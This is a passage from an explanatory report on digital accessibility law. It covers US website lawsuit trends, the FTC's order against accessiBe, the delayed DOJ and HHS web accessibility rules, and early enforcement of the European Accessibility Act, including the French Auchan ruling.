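| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

The total number of accessibility lawsuits rose by 27 per cent in 2025. Filings fell by about a third in New York, but they more than doubled in Florida and reached 585 in Illinois. Launey and Vu attribute the increase to lawyers new to the field.

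The count of four federal cases in California is misleading because plaintiffs there have moved to state court. In federal court, they face the Ninth Circuit's rule against suing online-only businesses and judges who often refuse to hear the accompanying state claims for damages (JD Supra, *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*). *Who gets sued* (LoPresti, 2026) compares Seyfarth's four cases with a count by the accessibility company EcomBack that includes state courts. EcomBack found 787 website cases in California in 2025 and 3,948 nationwide.

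UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* has a higher total of 5,114 lawsuits. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted 3,195 federal cases and 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. It also included lawsuits about mobile apps and video, and stopped counting on 15 December. Its federal figure is within 3 per cent of Seyfarth's, so state cases account for nearly all of the difference.

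UsableNet and Seyfarth still disagree about the trend. UsableNet reports that federal filings fell slightly in 2025, which would require a 2024 count above 3,195, but Seyfarth found 2,452 that year. EcomBack's total rose by 24 per cent, which favors Seyfarth's account of an increase. State figures are less reliable than federal ones. UsableNet's monthly numbers for California total only 226, less than a third of EcomBack's 787, and LoPresti notes that no publisher says how it treats a case that appears in both state and federal records.

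The most prominent figure for 2026 comes from Vu and her colleagues, who counted 5,006 federal Title III lawsuits in the first half of the year, 9 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. That total covers every kind of Title III case, including those about physical barriers such as a missing ramp. Websites accounted for 3,117 of the 8,667 Title III cases in 2025, or 36 per cent. LoPresti cites two website-only counts for 2026. EcomBack counted 1,037 state and federal cases from January to March, about 5 per cent above its quarterly average for 2025, and UsableNet counted 363 digital cases in June.

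The latest monthly figure, from Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), is 160 federal cases in October. This may well be too low, because in November 2025 the same publisher's *Monthly Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* listed 60 cases, while Seyfarth found 231.

### Repeat plaintiffs and the question of standing

Accessibility.com closely read 92 of October's 160 complaints. Repeat plaintiffs had brought 97 per cent of them, and one of those plaintiffs had 117 earlier cases in Accessibility.com's archive. A single firm, Gottlieb & Associates, filed 34 per cent, down from 55 per cent in September. Nearly all the complaints (96 per cent) alleged that a site did not work with a screen reader, and in 59 per cent the plaintiff sought to represent a nationwide class. Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* reports that another firm, Mizrahi Kroub,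 has filed more than 3,000 such cases in federal court. Vu found that one plaintiff, represented by one law firm, brought all 121 website cases filed in Missouri in 2024 and 2025.

A blind person who tests many websites will find many faulty ones, so these numbers don't prove that the complaints are false. But a federal plaintiff must have standing, meaning a real injury of their own, and to get an injunction must also show that the injury is likely to recur. A tester who never wanted the product may fail on both points, as happened in August 2026 to the man who said he was shopping for Brazilian leather.

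In another New York case, the plaintiff sued Cuddle Clones, a company that makes custom plush replicas of people's pets. She said she had wanted a "pet toy", which the company does not sell. Judge Jeanette Vargas noticed that the plaintiff had filed more than 57 such lawsuits, 22 of them over purchases she said she had attempted within four days. The items ranged from vitamins to a solar generator. Neither side had raised the issue, but Vargas ordered them to exchange evidence and attend a hearing on whether the plaintiff had meant to buy anything.

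A defendant can also end a federal case by repairing its site. Vu's blog describes a case before another judge in the same New York court, in which a blind plaintiff complained of being unable to buy sunglasses online. The retailer showed that it had worked with an accessibility consultant since 2023 and had fixed the one minor fault the consultant found related to the purchase. The plaintiff offered no evidence in reply. Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the case because there was nothing left for an injunction to correct. Of all the rulings on mass filing, this one gives companies the best incentive, because it rewards work on the website itself. However, the plaintiff can still bring claims under state and city law in a New York state court.

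Stricter standing rules have had a similar effect. Federal cases in New York have fallen by 60 per cent since 2022, and Vu thinks many plaintiffs have moved to state courts, where the requirements are looser.

### Quick payments or private enforcement

Critics say that mass filing moves money to lawyers without making websites easier to use, and that it burdens the businesses least able to afford a defence. Barclay Damon, which advises companies, says the targets are mainly small businesses. UsableNet's figures partly support this. In 2025, 64 per cent of the companies sued had annual revenue below $25 million, but more than a third of the 500 largest online retailers were also sued.

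The Justice Department has made a similar criticism. Vu reported in early 2026 that the department had objected to a proposed class settlement over a website because the promised changes would not meaningfully improve accessibility and the payments favored the lawyers over the disabled people they represented. The department also audited the settlement administrator's website and said it was not fully accessible.

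Missouri's legislature responded with a law that took effect on 28 August 2026. It lets a business sue the people behind a website lawsuit if their main purpose was to extract a payment "due to the costs of defending the action in court". In the example of the Californian shop, defending the case would cost $30,000, which makes a $12,000 settlement attractive even when the claim is worthless. A judge can order the plaintiff and the lawyers to pay the business's legal costs, plus a penalty of up to three times the fees awarded. The law also presumes a suit is abusive if the business received written notice of the problem and began substantial repairs in good faith within 90 days.

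The notice period should produce some repairs without a lawsuit, but it also lets a business ignore accessibility until the first letter arrives. Nobody yet knows whether the law will deter weak cases, and Vu could find no lawsuit brought under a similar Kansas law from 2023.

Defenders of private lawsuits point out that few others enforce the law. Feingold writes on her page about accessibility laws worldwide that "implementation and enforcement breathe life into laws". Many lawyers have left the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division since the second Trump administration began, and Vu does not expect the department to become more aggressive soon. Even the H&R Block case began as a private lawsuit, eight months before the government joined.

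Repeat plaintiffs are also a predictable result of how Congress wrote the ADA. Few people would sue over one unlabelled button if the most they could win was an order to fix it, so most cases come from people who sue often and lawyers who can spread their costs across many lawsuits.

UsableNet found that 1,427 of the federal cases in 2025, or 45 per cent, were against companies that had already faced a lawsuit. This figure doesn't show whether settlements lead to repairs or whether the companies deserved a second suit. Some of the companies probably paid and changed nothing, but a settlement with one blind customer does not stop another from suing over the same site, and each new page can introduce new faults.

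Ending private lawsuits would leave very little enforcement, as their defenders argue. But the critics are right that a payment is a poor measure of success, and some lawyers for disabled people share this concern. In her article on the Bank of America agreement, Feingold named lack of transparency as a warning sign of unethical legal tactics in this field. She publishes her agreements, so anyone can see what each company promised. When a settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the company agreed to fix anything.

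### Lawsuits drafted with AI and the accessiBe order

AI tools have made it cheaper to sue. Vu (2025) found that people without lawyers were filing 40 per cent more federal Title III lawsuits a month, on average, in 2025 than in 2024. She links the rise to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, because her firm's clients had received an unusual number of complaints that seemed to involve these tools. The figure covers all Title III cases, not only those about websites, and it doesn't show how many of the plaintiffs used AI.

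Defending these cases may also cost more. In Seyfarth's *Minh Vu Discusses the Rise of AI‑Driven Pro Se Litigation* (2026), Vu describes opponents who answered her firm's filings within an hour. A defence lawyer can take much longer to read and answer each reply. The cost of filing falls while the cost of defence, D, rises, so a company has more reason to settle even when the claim is weak.

A business that fears lawsuits may also look for a cheap way to prevent them. accessiBe sold accessWidget, a website plug-in that it marketed as using AI to fix accessibility problems automatically. In one advertisement, quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, the company promised compliance with the ADA and WCAG "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

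In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with accessiBe. The FTC alleged that the company's product, accessWidget, did not make every customer's website meet WCAG, and its complaint listed failures with basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid articles as independent reviews.

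The FTC made its order against accessiBe final on 21 April 2025. Under the *Decision and Order*, accessiBe paid $1 million without admitting or denying the allegations. For 20 years it may not claim that an automated product can make any website meet WCAG, or keep it compliant as the content changes, unless it has reliable evidence from qualified people. Each violation could cost it up to $51,744.

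The FTC could act against accessiBe because the company had made a specific claim to its customers that, according to the complaint, was false. The FTC does not enforce the ADA, and no law required accessiBe to sell a tool that met WCAG. WCAG's testable criteria made the company's claim much easier to check than a vague promise of "accessibility" would have been.

The order restricts what accessiBe can say, but the company can still sell its widget, and a shop that installs it remains responsible for its own website. LoPresti cites EcomBack's finding that 983 of the lawsuits in 2025, about a quarter, were against sites with an accessibility widget from some supplier. Installing a widget is therefore no guarantee against being sued, but determining whether widgets raise or lower the risk would require knowing how many similar sites use them.

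## US rules for government websites and technology purchases

Private businesses in the United States have had to infer what counts as an accessible website from court orders and other companies' settlements. Federal agencies have had a written technical standard since December 2000, which they apply to the technology they buy as well as the technology they build. State and local governments received a standard in April 2024, with at least two years to prepare, but the Justice Department postponed compliance four days before the first deadline.

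### Section 508 and federal purchasing

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986, but it had little force until Congress rewrote it in 1998. Since then, federal agencies have had to ensure that the technology they develop, buy, maintain or use gives disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's, unless this would impose an undue burden on the agency. Congress left the Access Board, a small federal agency, to write the technical standards.

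The board published its first standards in December 2000, and agencies had to follow them from June 2001. They included sixteen rules for websites, of which the board treated eleven as consistent with Priority 1 checkpoints in WCAG 1.0 and wrote the other five itself. One of the five required a way to skip repeated navigation links, which Southwest Airlines' site lacked when Access Now sued. The rule didn't apply to Southwest because Section 508 binds only federal agencies.

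In January 2017 the board replaced its own web rules with Levels A and AA of WCAG 2.0, which it incorporated by reference. It also applied most of the criteria to documents and software. Agencies had to comply from January 2018, and the federal standard fell out of date less than five months later, when W3C published version 2.1 in June.

A federal agency that needs a payroll system has to include accessibility in its requirements. If no product fully meets the standards, the agency should buy the one that meets them best and still does the job. A supplier can sell inaccessible software without violating Section 508, but it may lose a federal sale. If it makes its software more accessible to win that sale and sells the same version to everyone, its other customers get the improvements too.

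Federal buyers can't easily test every product, so suppliers report on the accessibility of their own products. In 2001 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, worked with the government's purchasing agency to create a form for this, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. The form lists each requirement, and the supplier states whether the product supports, partially supports or does not support it, and adds remarks. A payroll company whose date picker has #777777 labels on a white background might write "partially supports" beside the contrast criterion and explain the fault. Later editions also cover the European standard EN 301 549.

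Nobody has to certify the completed form. A supplier that tests carefully and admits to twenty faults can look worse than a competitor that tested nothing and wrote "supports" on every line, so a careful agency asks for evidence or runs its own tests. If the agency buys an inaccessible product, a disabled employee can file a complaint against the agency or sue it, but Section 508 gives her no claim against the supplier. The system depends on agencies checking suppliers' claims, and many federal websites still do not meet the standard.

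### Fourteen years of rulemaking

State and local governments had a general duty under Title II of the ADA but no technical standard to meet. On 26 July 2010 the Justice Department announced that it was considering web rules for governments and private businesses. It suggested deadlines of six months to two years and received about 400 comments, according to the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026). In 2015 it split the project in two, and in May 2016 it asked for more comments on the rule for governments. One commenter wanted governments to comply immediately, while the city of Portland suggested giving them ten years.

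The first Trump administration withdrew both notices on 26 December 2017, saying it was evaluating whether specific web standards were "necessary and appropriate". Members of Congress then asked the Justice Department to address the growing number of website lawsuits. In September 2018 Stephen Boyd, an assistant attorney general, replied that without a regulation businesses had flexibility in how they met the ADA's general requirements, and that failing to meet a voluntary technical standard did not necessarily violate the Act. His letter gave defendants a useful argument, but it also confirmed that the Act applied to websites.

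In March 2022, under President Biden, the department published guidance for governments and businesses. It described common barriers, such as missing text alternatives and forms without labels, and recommended WCAG and the Section 508 standards as references. The guidance created no new obligations and still let organisations choose how to make their online services accessible, so WCAG remained optional for both groups twelve years after the first notice.

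The department reopened the rulemaking in August 2023, but only for governments. It asked 67 questions, received about 345 comments and published the final rule on 24 April 2024. By then it had concluded that the general duty and voluntary standards had not produced widespread equal access, a conclusion the National Federation of the Blind (2026) later pointed to in a lawsuit defending the rule. The new rule gave Title II what Abbott and colleagues call precision, which it had lacked.

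### What the 2024 rule requires

The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024) made WCAG 2.1 Level AA mandatory for the websites and mobile apps through which state and local governments offer services. Disability advocates had asked for version 2.2, which adds criteria that help people with certain cognitive disabilities, but the department considered 2.1 a better balance for governments and web developers.

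The rule also covers content that governments provide through "contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". A city that collects parking fees through a contractor's app is therefore responsible for whether people with disabilities can use it. The city can't change the contractor's code itself, so it has to choose a supplier whose app already meets the accessibility standard or write the standard into the contract, much as federal agencies do under Section 508.

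Five kinds of content are exempt, within limits:

- archived material that the government keeps only for reference or research and has not changed
- older documents, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, unless people still use them to obtain a service
- posts by members of the public, such as comments on a council's message board
- password-protected documents about a particular person, property or account, such as a household's water bill
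- social media posts that predate the government's compliance deadline.

A 2019 PDF of council minutes can stay as it is, but a PDF from the same year must be made accessible if residents still use it to apply for a building permit. The department had also proposed exempting some password-protected course material at schools and universities, but dropped that exemption after reading the public comments.

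Like businesses under Title III, governments can claim a fundamental alteration or an undue burden. They also don't break the rule if they can prove that a fault has only a minimal effect on disabled people's access. A city website with #777777 text on a white background would fail the contrast criterion, but the city might have a good argument under this provision, while an unlabelled "Submit" button on a benefits form would be much harder to excuse.

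Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Smaller ones had until 26 April 2027, as did special districts, which run single services such as water or transport.

In its economic analysis, the department estimated that the rule would cost $16.9 billion in the first year and about $2 billion a year after that. It expected average costs to stay below 1 per cent of revenue, including for small governments, and benefits to exceed costs by $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

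### The extension of April 2026

The second Trump administration signalled in September 2025 that it might propose changes to make the rule cheaper. It would have had to publish a draft and consider comments before changing the rule. Instead, on 13 February 2026, White House regulatory reviewers listed an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has seen it. LFLegal's *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026) reports that disability advocates requested meetings with the reviewers, who finished their review on 7 April and cancelled the meetings still scheduled.

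On 20 April the Department of Justice (2026) moved the deadline for larger governments to 26 April 2027 and for smaller governments and special districts to 26 April 2028. The change took effect the same day, and the public could comment afterwards.

The department's main reason was that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. It had received complaints from university and school associations, a congressman, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small organisations. One school association surveyed 60 members and found that many districts would need to hire staff and would struggle to pay for the work. The congressman wrote that generative AI could not yet reliably repair science and mathematics materials in bulk. The department agreed that AI could not reliably repair inaccessible content in bulk, and added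 that governments were using AI to produce new content that might also be inaccessible.

The department's other main concern was lawsuits. Individuals can sue under Title II for an injunction and legal fees, so the department could not protect governments by announcing that it would not enforce the deadline. It also suggested that foreign actors might fund lawsuits to disrupt American government, but cited no examples.

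Finally, the department said governments lacked fair notice because the rule linked to W3C pages that could change. The 2018 standard itself is fixed, but it links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit, and a banner on the standard's page calls it "outdated". The department's concern about the explanatory pages has a little merit, because developers rely on them to interpret the criteria. One page, for example, contains W3C's ban on rounding contrast ratios. But W3C treats these pages as guidance, and editing them doesn't change the standard. The National Federation of the Blind notes that the rule names the June 2018 version, links to a permanent copy and says newer versions won't apply automatically. The department could have fixed any remaining confusion with a short clarification.

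### What a year's delay saves

The department estimates that the delay saves $2.775 billion in present value over ten years. It discounts future costs by 7 per cent a year, so a dollar spent a year from now counts as about 93 cents today. On the original schedule, governments would spend $16.949 billion in the first year and $1.99 billion in each of the next nine. On the new one, they would spend nothing in the first year, $16.949 billion in the second and $1.99 billion in each of the last eight.

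The saving has two parts, in millions of dollars:

paying the large cost a year later = 16,949/1.07 − 16,949/1.07² = 1,036

paying one fewer year of running costs = 1,990/1.07² = 1,738

These add up to 2,774, which matches the department's figure apart from rounding. More than 60 per cent of the saving comes from counting one fewer year of running costs in a fixed ten-year period, because governments go a year longer without having to provide accessible websites. The department said it could not quantify the benefits that disabled people would lose.

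The calculation also assumes that governments had spent nothing on compliance before the delay. Many had been preparing for two years, so the true saving is probably smaller. In 2024, the department estimated that these longer deadlines would bring net benefits of $1.3 billion a year, compared with $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion under the original ones. It now says the longer timetable better matches what governments can do. That may be true, but the department did not produce a new estimate of the benefits.

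### Objections to the delay

The National Federation of the Blind sued the Justice Department in Maryland on 21 May 2026, arguing that it should have asked for comments first. An agency can skip that step for good cause, and the department said it had no time before the deadline. The federation replied that the two main letters the department relied on dated from May 2025, almost a year earlier, and that in one of them university associations had said their members were preparing to comply. The department's September 2025 announcement, made seven months before the deadline, also weakens its claim of urgency.

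The department's second argument for skipping public comment was that it had already considered the longer timetable in 2023 and 2024. But it had rejected that timetable because a longer wait would prolong the exclusion of disabled people. Those who had supported the original dates could reasonably expect a chance to respond before the department reversed that decision.

The federation also described the harm to blind people. The original deadline would have applied to larger governments during the November 2026 midterm elections, when voters would need registration forms and information about candidates. The department accepted that some people might have to request accessible documents and wait for them. In 2024, it had found that asking for help with a form could involve long delays or require people to give their bank details and Social Security numbers over the phone.

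The evidence on costs is mixed. The National Association of Counties, which represents more than 3,000 counties, surveyed its members before the delay and received only 18 replies. Those counties thought the 2024 cost estimates were accurate or too high, but still more than they had budgeted. The National League of Cities said its members had received quotes of $10,000 to $20,000 for one-time repairs and estimates of up to $70,000 a year. It also said that more than 16,000 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 people and may have budgets of $2 million or less. A yearly cost of $70,000 would be 3.5 per cent of a $2 million budget, well above the department's average. The league didn't give the size of the places that received these quotes, so the comparison may exaggerate the burden. Still, the case for more time is much stronger for small towns than for large cities, but the department gave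 both the same extra year.

Delaying the compliance date also permanently weakens the rule for some content. The exemptions for older documents and social media posts cover those a government publishes before its compliance date, so the delay exempts another year's worth. If a large city posted a PDF of its council minutes in June 2026, the original rule would have required the city to make the PDF accessible, but under the new date it may never have to.

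### The health department's parallel rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own web rule on 9 May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule covers organisations that HHS funds, including state agencies, universities, hospitals and small clinics. It also requires WCAG 2.1 AA. Organisations with 15 or more employees had to comply by 11 May 2026.

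HHS announced a one-year delay on 7 May, again four days before the deadline. The table shows the changes to both rules.

| Who must comply | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State and local governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |
| HHS-funded organisations with 15 or more employees | 11 May 2026 | 11 May 2027 |
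| HHS-funded organisations with fewer than 15 employees | 10 May 2027 | 10 May 2028 |

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) relies partly on the letters from cities and counties. It also cites community health centres that were working towards WCAG but struggling with electronic documents and with making their sites usable by keyboard alone. HHS had expected few organisations to claim an undue burden, but now thought that many small ones could make a persuasive case for it.

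HHS defended the purpose of the rule more than some of its correspondents did. Talkiatry, an online psychiatry practice, wrote that the requirements brought no "material benefits". HHS disagreed, noting that a patient who can't use a telehealth site because of its design is denied care by an organisation that receives public money. But HHS said it had received no recent comments from disabled people or their organisations about the web requirements, and it delayed the rule without asking for any. The National Federation of the Blind's lawsuit challenges this delay too.

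### Possible changes to the substance

Both departments said they planned further rulemaking on the substance of their rules and would consider publishing proposals during the extra year. If they published none and saw no reason for another delay, they expected to enforce the rules from the new dates. A government deciding whether to spend money on its website therefore knows the current deadline but not whether the requirements will still be in place by then.

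In June 2026 the SBA Office of Advocacy urged the Justice Department to withdraw the rule, arguing that Congress had not clearly authorized it (*Advocacy Recommends that DOJ Withdraw ADA Accessibility Rule for Small Governments*, 2026). Failing that, the office wanted an exemption for governments serving fewer than 10,000 people. It said some small governments were already removing material or shutting down their websites because of the cost and the risk of lawsuits, though its summary gives no figures. The counties' association had asked for the same exemption, along with a period in which governments could fix faults before being found in violation.

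The Justice Department does not appear to have proposed new requirements since then. Its compliance guide, *State and Local Governments* (2026), is dated 29 July and still suggests steps for meeting the rule. On 2 November, Sims (2026) treated the extended deadline as current and called it tight in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*. Her emphasis on procurement makes sense, because a city that signs a three-year software contract now may still be using the product when the rule takes effect.

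HHS has retreated from another disability protection. At the end of August it joined states that were suing it and asked a court to strike regulatory language favouring care in the community over institutions, according to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026). This makes a further weakening of the web rules more plausible, although the dispute isn't about websites.

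### Duties that remain in force

During the delay, state and local governments must still make their online services accessible under the general duty in Title II of the ADA, as the Department of Justice acknowledged when it moved the dates. They must communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others, and individuals can still sue them. Section 504 imposes similar duties on organisations that receive federal money. For example, HHS said it still expects the operators of a state Medicaid website to make reasonable changes so that eligible disabled people can apply. Many states also have their own accessibility rules, some stricter than the federal rule.

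The delay mainly affects what a plaintiff has to prove. Suppose a blind woman can't renew her parking permit on her city's website because the payment button has no label. She can sue now, but she has to show that the city denied her equal access. The city may argue that its telephone service was good enough. Once the rule applies, she can point to the success criterion that the button fails, and the city then has to show that an exemption or defence applies.

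Private businesses in general still have no comparable federal rule, in force or pending, although HHS's standard will apply to private hospitals, clinics and universities that receive HHS funding. When the Justice Department resumed rulemaking on government websites in 2023, it did not revive its plan for a Title III rule. Launey and Vu (2025) reported that the department planned to review its Title II and Title III regulations and decide whether to keep, change or rescind them, but had set no date.

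## European accessibility law and its first court rulings

Unlike most American businesses, private companies in the European Union are subject to an accessibility law that expressly covers their websites and provides for a technical standard. The European Accessibility Act (EAA) has applied to online shops, banks and many other consumer services since 28 June 2025. Courts first ruled on it in May and June 2026, in two cases about French supermarkets. The case against Auchan failed because of the company's size, while a court ordered Carrefour to fix its website and app within six months.

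### From advice to directives

In June 2000 EU leaders endorsed an action plan, eEurope 2002, that asked member states to apply WCAG to public websites by the end of 2001. The European Parliament went further in 2002 and called for Double-A conformance. Nobody could enforce either text against a government.

Europe next turned to public purchasing, as the United States had. In 2005 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Europe's three standards bodies to write accessibility requirements that public buyers could put into contracts. They published EN 301 549 as a voluntary standard in 2014. Its chapter on websites adopted the Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0, and other chapters covered software, documents, telephones and hardware.

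The first binding law was the Web Accessibility Directive of October 2016, which covers public bodies. A directive requires every member state to achieve a result but lets each one write its own national law. EqualWeb, an accessibility company, lists the deadlines as September 2019 for new public websites, September 2020 for older ones and June 2021 for mobile apps. Governments must check their public sites and report the results to the Commission. The French government's *France WAD monitoring report 2025* (2025) uses data from the state's digital department and Arcom, the broadcasting and online media regulator.

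The EAA followed in April 2019 and, despite its name, is also a directive. It covers products such as computers, smartphones, ticket machines, payment terminals, televisions and e-readers, according to DGCCRF (2025), the French consumer protection authority. It also covers services, including e-commerce, which means almost any website or app through which a consumer can make a contract with a business. Some services that rely on older equipment have an extra five years to comply, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that online shops can't use this extension, so even existing ones had to comply on the first day.

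Service providers are exempt if they have fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A larger business can argue that accessibility would fundamentally alter its service or impose a disproportionate burden. These defences resemble those in the ADA, but an American business can wait until someone sues before raising them. In France, a company that relies on either defence has to notify the authorities through an official website (Editions Multimedia, 2026).

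### How the presumption of conformity works

The EAA says that websites must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are WCAG's four general principles. A web developer can't test a page for "robust" any more easily than for the ADA's "full and equal enjoyment". The EU fills this gap in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn the law's general requirements into detailed ones.
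2. The standards bodies write a new standard or revise an existing one. For the EAA, they revised EN 301 549.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a product or service that meets this harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission uses the same procedure for many other products, including radio equipment.

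If a Belgian shoe shop's checkout passes a test against a standard that has been through all four steps, an inspector who still thinks the checkout breaks the law has to show why. If the checkout fails one requirement, the shop loses the presumption of conformity, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can still try to prove that the checkout is perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. EqualWeb's timeline is therefore wrong to state that private products and services "must conform with EN 301 549".

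The US rule for state and local governments, by contrast, makes WCAG itself compulsory. The European method gives companies more freedom and should be easier to keep up to date, because the Commission can cite a new version of the standard without amending the directive. In December 2018, it cited a version based on WCAG 2.1 for public websites, six months after W3C published those guidelines. But W3C published WCAG 2.2 in October 2023, and the Commission has not yet cited a version that includes it.

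Luken (2026), in *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!*, reports that that version came out on 2 September 2026. It adds the six new Level A and AA criteria from WCAG 2.2, including a minimum size for buttons and an alternative to dragging items across the screen. It also expands the rules on real-time text, which lets the other person in a conversation read each letter as it is typed. A company that offers video calls could therefore meet WCAG 2.2 and still fall short of the European standard.

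The expected date for the Commission to cite the new version of the standard keeps moving. In June 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the citation between July and September. Luken first reported a date of about 30 November, then changed it to 22 January 2027. Until the Commission cites the new version, meeting it creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission cited the previous version only for the public-sector directive, so online shops have spent more than 17 months under the EAA without the legal protection that a harmonised standard is supposed to give.

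A shop could argue, as Domino's did, that it lacked fair notice, but its case would be weaker because the EAA clearly covers online shops and companies have long known that the standard would be a revision of EN 301 549.

National law can delay the change further. Luken points out that some countries' laws refer to EN 301 549 without a version number, so the new version could take effect there without further legislation. Other countries may have to amend their rules. France tests websites with its own method, the RGAA, which LFLegal describes as complying with WCAG 2.1.

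### National authorities in the first 18 months

Each member state chooses its own enforcement authority, so a shop that sells in five countries may have to deal with five authorities. The table shows what some of them have done, mainly as reported by Taylor Wessing and by Silktide (2026), which sells accessibility software.

| Country | Authority | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | MLBF, a joint authority of the federal states | Opened in September 2025 and is questioning companies that reported their own faults |
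| Netherlands | Authority for Consumers and Markets | Relied on companies' own reports until mid-October 2025, then began audits and investigations |
| Sweden | Post and Telecom Authority | Began reviewing online shops in October 2025 and expanded its programme from 28 sites to 39 in March 2026 |
| Italy | AGID, the digital agency | Since May 2026, has given companies a deadline for repairs before starting formal proceedings |
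| France | DGCCRF, the consumer authority | Began checks in June 2025 and expects the first results in early 2027 |

The Swedish authority has also inspected laptops, phones and tablets. Its first inspection focused on administrative requirements and the information that manufacturers give consumers, according to LFLegal.

Germany's authority scans websites with automated tools and prioritizes services that people need in everyday life and that have many customers. It also treats companies' own admissions of inaccessibility as a sign of risk. According to Taylor Wessing, businesses that told the authority in 2025 about inaccessible parts of their websites are now receiving follow-up questions.

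This is an efficient way to find faults, but it can penalise honesty. If two German shops have the same unlabelled buttons and only one reports the problem, the authority sends that shop a letter and may never contact the other. American software suppliers face the same problem when they fill in accessibility reports for federal buyers.

The German authority partly offsets this by taking cooperation into account. Companies that repeatedly break the rules or show little willingness to cooperate can expect closer attention later. Its automated scans should also catch some companies that stay silent.

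France also invites companies to report that a product or service doesn't comply, or to claim an exemption, using the DGCCRF's *Déclaration de non-conformité ou invocation d'une exemption aux obligations d'accessibilité numérique*. Deboisière (2026), in *Accessibilité numérique*, advises businesses to declare a fault rather than let inspectors discover it. This is good advice only if inspectors are likely to find the fault anyway. The results due in early 2027 may give companies a better idea of how likely that is.

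In Germany, competitors, consumers and associations can also take businesses to court, and some have sent warning letters. An automatic widget like the one accessiBe sold may not protect a business there either. LFLegal cites a report by Chris Yoong that BIK, a German organisation whose audit method regulators respect, won't certify websites that use such widgets.

Penalties have been rare. The French consumer authority can order a company to comply and set a penalty for delay, but Norton Rose Fulbright had found no sanctions by the authority when it described these powers. The largest financial penalty Silktide found in Europe was in Norway, which is outside the EU but follows many of its rules. Norwegian authorities imposed a charge of 50,000 kroner (roughly €4,500) a day on a public health portal with persistent faults.

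French public websites have a different regulator, Arcom. Since September 2023, only Arcom has been able to establish that a digital service breaks the accessibility rules, according to a document from the Tribunal administratif de Paris. In June 2026, associations of blind and partially sighted people announced a class action against the tax administration over its website. In July, Arcom gave the ministry responsible for the site nine months to correct several faults, according to RTL's *Déclaration de revenus, consultation de l’avis d’imposition, messagerie… Le site des impôts* (2026). The deadline for older public-sector websites to comply had passed almost six years earlier.

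### Auchan and the €250 million threshold

The supermarket cases also began with associations rather than a regulator. Two French disability groups, apiDV and Droit Pluriel, collected accounts from visually impaired shoppers and formed a committee of blind and partially sighted testers to audit shopping websites. On 7 July 2025, nine days after the EAA took effect, they sent formal notices giving Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and the frozen food chain Picard until 1 September to make their online shops accessible. In November the associations went to court seeking interim orders, which are meant to stop continuing harm quickly, before a full trial.

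The court in Lille ruled on Auchan first, on 5 May 2026 by most accounts, though Taylor Wessing gives the date as 6 May. The court called the site's accessibility "fairly low", and the associations' audit had found strong or major failures in 13 of the 19 areas tested. Auchan did not contest the finding that its website fell short of the standards, but it won because of a conflict between two French laws.

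The older law, passed in 2005, originally required accessible online services only from public bodies and organisations with a public service mission. In 2018, France extended it to private companies with a turnover above €250 million, well before the EU required anything similar. In 2023, France added Article L. 412-13 to its Consumer Code to implement the EAA, which exempts only very small service providers. The new article applies "without prejudice to" the accessibility provisions of the 2005 law.

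The associations had sued Auchan E-Commerce, the subsidiary that runs the online shop. Its turnover was €182 million in 2023 and €144 million in 2024, many times the EAA's €2 million limit but below the older French law's €250 million threshold. The judge decided that the new article had not displaced the older law, applied the older law's threshold and dismissed the case.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* (2026) quotes the judge's explanation that a law written "without prejudice to" another "has no effect on the application of another rule", so the other rule may also apply. This seems to support the associations, because if both laws apply, Auchan's exemption from the older one doesn't determine whether it must obey the newer one. The judge treated a phrase that keeps the 2005 law in force as if it also added that law's threshold to the Consumer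 Code.

The law firm offers several other grounds on which the judge could have ruled for the associations. The 2005 law covers every kind of online public communication service, while the EAA covers a fixed list, so "without prejudice" could mean only that large companies whose services are not on that list keep their duties under the 2005 law. When two laws conflict, judges also usually prefer the newer one and the more specific one, and the Consumer Code article is both. EU law also requires national judges to interpret their own law, as far as possible, in a way that achieves a directive's purpose.

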